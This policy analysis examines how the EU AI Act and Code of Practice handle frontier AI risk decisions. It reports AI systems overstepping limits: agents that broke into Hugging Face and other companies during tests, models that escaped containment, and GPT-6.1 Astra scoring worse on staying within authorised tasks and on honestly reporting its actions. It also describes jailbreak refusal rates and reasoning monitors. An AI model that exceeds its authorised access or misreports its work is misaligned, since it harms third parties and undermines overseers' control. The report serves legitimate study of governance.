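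Anthropic has also made frequent smaller revisions. According to its list of versions, it issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 between early April and late May 2026, and version 3.3 changed one of its weapons thresholds. Frequent revision can be a sign of care in a fast-moving field, but it also means that anyone checking a decision has to find out which version applied when the decision was made.

### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

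OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company may release a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires them during development as well. For cyberattacks, its definition of Critical matches the definition of Tier 3 in the framework written for the Code almost word for word.

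In 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and said the Critical one "sounds extremely high". Within about a year and a half, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

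An accident had already made OpenAI cautious. During a hacking test, agents running on its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the incident and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so the rating and the accident were separate reasons to slow down.

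On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on the new test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

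OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The company had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk far enough, and listed several improvements:

- Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59 per cent.
- In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never did.
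- Automatic monitors check the model's reasoning and actions in use and can stop a task.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on different terms to different customers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its strongest hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work.

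The criterion for the rating was already in the framework of May 2026, more than two months before OpenAI announced its suspicion. It was only partly measurable, because no score can be used to determine when a model can attack "many" critical systems. The published expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI made the cautious choice to treat them, together with the other results, as enough for the rating.

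OpenAI used the rating to decide how to release Astra. To decide whether to release it, the company had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk, and it has published no threshold for this. The share of trick requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, and other safeguards may have stopped many of the requests it did not refuse. But Astra was also more capable than its predecessor, so each request that got through could do more harm. OpenAI's public criteria do not show whether a share of 15 per cent would have been low enough.

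EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, and that both received a Critical rating for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced that both would be available in ChatGPT Work, in the programming tool Codex and to outside developers. The same rating had delayed another model in August, but OpenAI launched these two as ordinary products.

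Outside testers can improve a safeguard before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of biological risks that began on 26 October. With the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI responded with a version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the problem affected only one layer of protection. OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

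### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the task it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

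This decision was about what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, which was the subject of its predecessor's Critical rating. OpenAI's public tiers for loss of control mostly describe abilities, so a model could be more likely than its predecessor to go beyond its instructions and still be in the same tier.

OpenAI could measure both tendencies, and the result led it to cancel a planned product. It is much less clear whether the company had set the required standard beforehand. Jain's explanation suggests that the new model had to do at least as well as the old one. That rule would be reasonable, but it does not appear in the public framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework and demand stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described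 the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

An unwritten standard led OpenAI to be cautious here, but it could lead to a less cautious decision next time. Because OpenAI has published no limit on how much worse a new model may be, it could release one that did slightly worse on honesty but much better on everything customers pay for. That would break no published criterion, so outsiders would have little basis for holding the company to account.

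Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The case supports both points. OpenAI found a problem that probably nobody outside the company could have found as early, and it acted against its commercial interest. But the same people who found the problem also decided how serious it had to be to justify scrapping the model.

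### Thresholds for AI-accelerated research

If AI speeds up AI research enough, models may become dangerous faster than a company can prepare safeguards. Google and Anthropic each had two thresholds for this risk in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of Google's applied to models that substantially accelerate AI progress beyond its historical rate, and the other to models that can do all the work of an AI research team. Anthropic's higher threshold was the only one in its policy with a quantitative benchmark.

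OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in November 2026, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already covered AI self-improvement, but the Future of Life Institute had found a roughly quantitative baseline only for the Critical level. The High level was described in words.

OpenAI released both models on the same day, despite Astra's higher rating. The rating's only effect was that the company had to judge Astra's safeguards against this risk sufficient before releasing it.

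## Who can check and overrule the provider

OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to release GPT-6.2 Astra, as the invented CV company did when it accepted a 9 per cent error rate. Outsiders can question such decisions before and after the product goes on the market. Before release, the high-risk rules provide the stronger check, but only for some systems. After release, public authorities have strong powers under both sets of rules.

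### Conformity assessment of high-risk systems

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, the provider does it alone under a procedure in Annex VI. The CV company has to take three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and so on, meets the Act's requirements.
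2. It examines its own technical documentation to establish whether the tool meets the requirements, including those on risk management.
3. It verifies that the tool's design process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to read its reasons for the 9 per cent limit before the first customer uses the tool. The people who review the limit in the second step work for the company that set it, though they may still catch mistakes such as a missing test.

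The eighth area is biometrics, which includes facial recognition and software that infers people's emotions. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. So if the risk management standard is still unfinished in December 2027 and the Commission has adopted no common specification, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

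For AI in regulated products, the outside body that assesses the product under existing safety law, called a notified body, checks the AI requirements at the same time. A company that sells AI for reading medical scans, for example, deals with one notified body for both sets of requirements.

A notified body working under the AI Act's own procedure examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand further tests and, if those do not satisfy it, run tests itself. If it finds that the system does not meet the requirements, it refuses the certificate, and the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III uses and five for regulated products, so the provider has to justify its judgement again.

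This is a real veto, but it has two weaknesses. The provider chooses and pays the notified body. The notified body also has to apply the same Article 9, which contains no figure for acceptable risk. Notified bodies for medical devices have already struggled to decide where a manufacturer may stop reducing risk. A notified body would probably reject a limit that came with no reasons, but it is harder to predict whether it would reject a well-argued limit that it considered somewhat too high.

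The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III without a new law, after considering whether self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### What the AI Office receives before a release

Signatories of the Code give the AI Office two documents. The first is the Framework, which contains the company's criteria for accepting risk. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires companies to submit it unredacted within five business days of approving it internally. Companies must approve the Framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, so the AI Office should have the criteria about a week before the release.

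The second document is the Model Report, in which the company applies the criteria to a particular model. It includes:

- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins used
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

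The samples let officials see what the model did instead of relying on a score, and officials can ask for more samples. The second item commits the company in advance to updating the report if its justification no longer holds. For example, the invented AI company, which offers its model only to vetted security firms, might write that its justification depends on no one else having access. If a customer then leaked access, the company would have to update the report.

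A company must send the AI Office its Model Report only by the time the model goes on the market, so the report can arrive on the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided the company sends a shorter one without delay. In either case, the company can release the model without waiting for an answer, so the AI Office reviews most release decisions after the release.

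The AI Office learns more about a model whose provider has signed the Code of Practice than a national authority learns about a CV-screening tool. The signatory has to send the AI Office its reasoning about risk in a Model Report without being asked, whereas the CV tool's provider keeps its risk file and shows it to the authority on request. A model provider that has not signed the Code does not have to write a Model Report, but the Commission can demand its documentation.

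### Independent evaluators and the exceptions

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own testers. The external evaluators must know the field, have experience testing models and be able to protect confidential information. The company must give them enough time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

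There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer** than its reference model for the risk in question.
- **The company finds no qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It then has to take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

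A company that uses either exception must justify doing so in the Model Report. The second exception is probably necessary, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and without it a release could be blocked just because none of them was available. But it also gives companies less reason to offer evaluators good terms. Extra caution is supposed to make up for the missing test, and the company decides how much is enough.

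The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It does not specify when a fee becomes financial dependence. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI company would have more reason to avoid upsetting it than one with 20 clients. The evaluators' available reports go into the Model Report, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

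After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market. It must also give them the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's chains of thought. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are also exempt from this duty.

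Evaluators can find a problem that the company missed, as SecureBio did with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. They cannot stop a release.

| Product | Who assesses it before release | Outsider whose agreement the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | The provider | None |
| Facial recognition system, standards fully applied | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | None if the provider assesses itself |
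| Facial recognition system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | The notified body |
| AI for reading medical scans, as a regulated product | A notified body | The notified body |
| Frontier model covered by the Code | The provider and, unless an exception applies, independent evaluators | None |

### Orders against a system that complies

JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The national authorities' main powers over high-risk systems are in Articles 79 and 82.

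Article 79 applies when an authority has sufficient reason to believe that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It uses the definition of risk in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose and foreseeable use. The authority must therefore decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

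Suppose the authority learns that the CV tool wrongly rejects 15 per cent of qualified women with foreign degrees. It evaluates whether the tool complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, perhaps because the company never tested this group, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool, normally within 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the tool in its own country. It then informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states must act too. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

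Suppose the company did test this group, followed every applicable standard and recorded its reasons for accepting the 15 per cent. The authority might find no breach, but under Article 82 it can still require the company to remove the risk. That article covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

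Article 82 limits the value of the presumption of conformity. The presumption helps the company show that it obeyed the law, but an authority can demand a safer product without proving that the company broke the law. The authority can conclude that the result for one group is unacceptable without challenging the company's 9 per cent limit. It will need good evidence, since the company can challenge the order in court, and neither side has an official figure to cite.

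### The Commission's powers over models

Articles 90 to 93 give the Commission, acting through the AI Office, a series of increasingly strong powers over models.

**Alerts.** A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.

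**Evaluation.** The AI Office can test a model itself or through independent experts, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do this to assess whether the provider complies, if the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel.

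According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

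The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators can get as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers on which it runs. The Commission can require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months, which is a clearer test of independence than the Code gives.

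Such access would let the AI Office repeat the invented company's hacking test with better tools and more time. If the model broke into the simulated network in 70 per cent of attempts, instead of the 41 per cent the company reported, officials would have their own evidence against the company's assessment.

### What a provider can lose

The maximum fines are nearly the same under both sets of rules. Under Article 99, national authorities can fine a high-risk provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching its duties. Article 101 sets the same limits for model providers, whom the Commission can fine if they acted "intentionally or negligently". The higher amount applies, except that Article 99 uses the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Fines can reach €7.5 million or 1 per cent for lying to an authority about a high-risk system, and €35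 million or 7 per cent for prohibited practices such as social scoring.

For a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the CV company's turnover were €8 million, its maximum fine would be €240,000. That is less than half the €600,000 yearly cost of the second model, so the threat of one fine alone would not persuade the company to add it. An order to withdraw the tool would be a much greater threat, since the company could lose all its business in the EU.

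### Whether the AI Office can reject a criterion as too lax

Suppose the invented AI company had set its cyberattack tier at 60 per cent instead of 50 and released its model to everyone. It hired qualified testers and outside evaluators, applied a margin of 12 points, wrote a long justification and sent the AI Office everything on time, but the AI Office thinks the tier is much too high.

The company can argue that the AI Office can check only whether a provider followed the procedure. Article 55 sets no acceptable level of risk, so a company that has assessed and mitigated its risks can say it has met its duty. The Commission also endorsed the Code knowing that it leaves the criteria to the signatory. The company could add that fining it for a choice the Code left to signatories would be awkward, especially as nobody could have known in advance that 60 per cent was illegal.

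Article 93 also supports the company's position. It allows the Commission to request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not name Article 55. The legislators may have wanted the Commission to intervene in a company's risk management only when an evaluation has revealed a serious danger. The omission could also be a drafting mistake, though courts are reluctant to correct such mistakes to a company's disadvantage.

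The AI Office can reply that even the Code is not purely procedural. The Code requires risk tiers to be "appropriate", and the company must justify how using them "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. A justification that fails to show this does not meet the Code's requirements. One of the Code's recitals adds that signatories will interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

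The AI Office also has two good arguments under the Act. Article 92 separates evaluating compliance from investigating systemic risk, and listing systemic risk as a separate ground would add little if officials could look only at procedure. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the "relevant provisions" of the Act, without excluding Article 55. The omission in Article 93 therefore blocks one route to enforcing Article 55 but leaves the fine available.

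Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates the company's criterion from the risk of the particular model.

| What the AI Office wants | What it has to show | Strength of its case |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for this model | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, after an evaluation | Strong, even if the company followed the Code |
| A fine because the company skipped a required step | A breach of Article 55, committed intentionally or negligently | Strong if the step was necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
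| A fine because the tier was too lax | That risk management based on this tier did not adequately mitigate the risk | Strong for an absurd tier, weak for a debatable one |

The AI Office can therefore probably overrule the result, much as a national authority can under Article 82. It could also reject an absurdly high tier, but it would struggle to prove that 60 per cent was unlawful and 50 was not. No court has yet ruled on the question.

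If the Commission orders stronger safeguards for one model, the 60 per cent tier stays in the Framework, and the company can apply it to the next model. The AI Office would then have to evaluate that model too. The Commission could avoid this repetition by making a stricter tier binding, but only if the company first offered that tier as a commitment.

Whether a lax risk tier infringes the Act matters even more when the Commission wants to prevent a release. The implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage. But the Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act. If a lax tier is not an infringement, the AI Office needs to find some other breach, however serious the danger. A company might also dispute the Commission's power to impose these measures, because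 the regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that concern evaluations and fining procedures.

Even where the Commission's power is clear, it has no fixed limit on acceptable risk. The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" only sets a standard for the evidence. The first time the Commission orders a provider to reduce a risk, it will have to decide what level it would accept. The high-risk rules set no numerical limit either, but they require the remaining risk to be acceptable, so an authority can ask the provider directly why it is.

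### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

The Commission sent the first formal requests for information, including the additional questions on Article 55, on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than that. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set of questions concerned safety and the other copyright and transparency. The evaluation unit has 36 people, roughly one for each provider that received a request, although not all of these providers have models with systemic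 risk.

The AI Office also opened three channels for reporting problems: a complaint tool for the public, a channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on somebody else's model. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Whistleblowers could be particularly useful on acceptance criteria, because an employee may know that managers raised a tier after a disappointing test, which would be unlikely to appear in a Model Report.

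The summer's security incidents soon became the main test of the new powers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

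In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern facts and procedures, and the Commission would be going further if it took an official view on whether either company had accepted too much risk.

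Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission must open formal proceedings before it can fine a company, but it can demand information, evaluate a model or request measures without them. Once the Commission has notified a company of its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to respond in writing.

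The companies could object that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during internal testing. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before putting them on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

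The answer may depend partly on which model was involved. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion for unreleased models would not cover it, though OpenAI could still describe the test itself as research. The date is another difficulty because OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, when its duties under Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

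Signatories to the Code promise to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. If the Act turns out not to cover development, that promise will remain, but the Commission may be unable to punish a company for breaking it.

The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently verify claims about computing power and test results, and to escalate from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office already has the legal power to do most of this, but it is much less certain that it can do so for several frontier models a year with a unit of 36 people.

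### The readiness of national authorities

National authorities are further behind. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will supervise high-risk systems, including one that acts as a single point of contact. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to a European Parliament research service briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, and more may have notified it since.

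The delay has done limited harm so far, because the duties for Annex III uses do not begin until December 2027. After that, these authorities will be the first outsiders with the power to question most providers' judgements, since no notified body will have examined a CV tool or a credit-scoring system before its release. An authority that wants to use Article 82 against such a system will need staff who can test it, because a file that meets every requirement may contain no sign of the problem.

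## Where nobody answers for the decision to accept a risk

An authority can only overrule a decision that it knows about and can examine. Some decisions to accept an AI risk never reach an authority, and others reach it without reasons that anyone could test. An accountability gap exists when a company accepts a risk and at least one of four things is missing:

- a named decision-maker
- reasons that somebody outside the company can challenge
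- a reviewer with the power to reject those reasons
- a consequence if the decision was wrong

From December 2027, the invented CV company will have all four. It signs the declaration of conformity and records why it chose its 9 per cent limit. A market surveillance authority can reject that reasoning, and the company can then lose access to the market or pay a fine. The limit may still be too lax, but somebody can find that out and act on it.

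### Systems that providers take out of the high-risk class

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing those decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

The CV-screening tool could not use this exemption. It evaluates people's suitability for a job, which is profiling, and systems that profile people always count as high-risk. But a program that only copies details from CVs into a table for recruiters might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. If it leaves the qualifications column blank whenever it fails to recognise a foreign university, recruiters will reject some qualified people because of it.

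The provider of that program has accepted a risk much like the CV company's, but it doesn't have the duties in Article 9. It doesn't have to set a maximum error rate or test the program against one. Rejected applicants also have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only decisions based on high-risk systems.

Even so, the provider can't hide the decision completely, because it must document its assessment and register the system under its own name. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have abolished this registration. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, from the Future of Life Institute, describes a report that welcomed its reinstatement during the negotiations. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that suspects a system is wrongly classified can evaluate it and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified its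 system to avoid those rules also faces a fine.

The examples in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification should make far-fetched claims harder to defend. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

All four elements are present on paper, but the reviewer is the weak one, because an authority looks only if it becomes suspicious. A database entry about copying CVs into a table is unlikely to make it suspicious.

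### Harm outside the intended purpose

An employer that bought the CV tool for recruitment might later use it to choose which of its own staff to make redundant. The CV company never tested the tool for this. Under Article 9, the company should have dealt with the risk if it could reasonably have foreseen this misuse. Otherwise, nobody will have judged the risk before employees lose their jobs.

An authority can still fine the employer for ignoring the provider's instructions, which Article 26 requires it to follow. The employer may also become the provider, with all the duties in Article 9, if the new use counts as a "substantial modification" of the tool. That is uncertain, because the Act defines such a modification as a change to the system, and the employer has changed only whose CVs it feeds in.

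Written reasons may be missing. The Act requires mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights, so a private employer will usually be exempt. Other laws fill much of this gap. Data protection law may require the employer to assess the risks to its staff, and an employee who challenges a dismissal in a labour court can force the employer to justify it. Uses that other laws cover less closely are more worrying.

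### Reasons that the public sees only in summary

Signatories of the Code send the AI Office their full criteria and justifications but publish much less. They must publish a summary of the Framework and the Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A researcher who suspects that OpenAI's threshold scores for cyberattacks are too high therefore cannot check them.

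Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of which disguised requests got past a filter would help attackers. The public sees even less of most decisions about high-risk systems. The CV company, for example, never has to publish its reasons for the 9 per cent limit, even in summary.

By the definition above, this is not an accountability gap as long as the AI Office reads the full documents and is prepared to reject them. But a unit of 36 people will struggle to do that for every frontier model. Publishing more of these documents would let outside researchers help the Office find weak tests, at least where the details do not help attackers.

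### Providers that have not signed the safety chapter

Meta and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list of signatories that the Commission first published in August 2025. Companies can join at any time.

A provider that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55, but it doesn't have to write a Framework or a Model Report, and it hasn't promised to stop when it finds a risk unacceptable. The Act requires it to document how it evaluated the model and what the results were. It could therefore give the AI Office extensive test results without stating which result would have kept the model off the market.

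The other three elements are more fully met. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, which gives the AI Office a contact there. The Commission can demand an explanation, evaluate the model and impose the same fines as on a signatory. There are written reasons to examine, but only after the AI Office has made a formal request about Article 55 and the provider has answered it.

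The available consequences are weaker for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published such models. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it cannot remove the copies people already have. This would be true even if these companies signed the Code, so checking a model before release matters more.

### Models that a company uses only internally

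In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the report, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

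Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Recital 97, which explains the rules for models, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

The Code is broader because its rule against proceeding while risks are unacceptable also covers developing and using a model. Article 55 has similar wording and covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its placing on the market and use.

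One way to reconcile these texts is to apply Article 55 to the whole life of any model that eventually goes on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises one such argument. On that view, the Act already covers dangerous hacking abilities from pre-training onwards, so the AI Office can seek some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos model if the company plans to release it in the EU.

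But this reading depends on a planned release. If a company decided that its model was too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own research, the AI Office could lose its clearest legal basis for asking about it. The company might then use the model for years to write software or design the next model. Possible harms such as theft of the model and loss of control can occur even if the company never releases it.

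The Commission could reply that such a company does not meet the conditions in recital 97. If an internal model writes much of the code behind a chatbot that the company sells, the model's work is arguably essential to a product for others. A model used mainly to write product code is also hard to call an object of research. But a recital cannot create a duty, only explain one, and the duties in Article 55 apply to providers that put a model on the market.

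Signatories have in any case made a promise about internal use, and their Frameworks should explain how they keep it. Someone therefore makes the decision and gives some reasons for it. But the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may never see the justification for a particular internal model, and the Commission probably could not punish a signatory for a bad one. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to send a state agency regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

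The most serious gap in the rules for general-purpose models concerns models that a company considers too dangerous to release. These models may carry the greatest risks, but it is unclear who would review the company's decision to accept those risks and what consequences would follow.

### How the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in

A break-in at Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 made the exemption for testing a practical problem. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and published an account of it on 16 July (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). The company could tell that an AI agent was responsible and, according to DW, suspected that the agent came from a leading AI company. A few days later, OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own.

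高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, criticised the EU for learning of the incident from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the break-in. If the notice arrived before the blog post, the criticism may not be entirely fair. Either way, the EU depended on OpenAI to tell it whose models were involved, which supports Benifei's broader point.

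Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. Lawyers disagree about whether the reporting duty covered the break-in.

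Part of the disagreement is about severity. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a technology company may cause none of these. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, therefore say the incident arguably fell outside the definition. They note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding.

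The Code is clearer about timing. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI had signed the Code, so it had promised more than the Act clearly requires.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covered the test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. DIGITAL SME, which represents small technology companies, replies that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

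The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. As MLex (2026) points out, it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Act's definition of real-world testing fits an escape badly, because it describes a temporary test that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to collect data.

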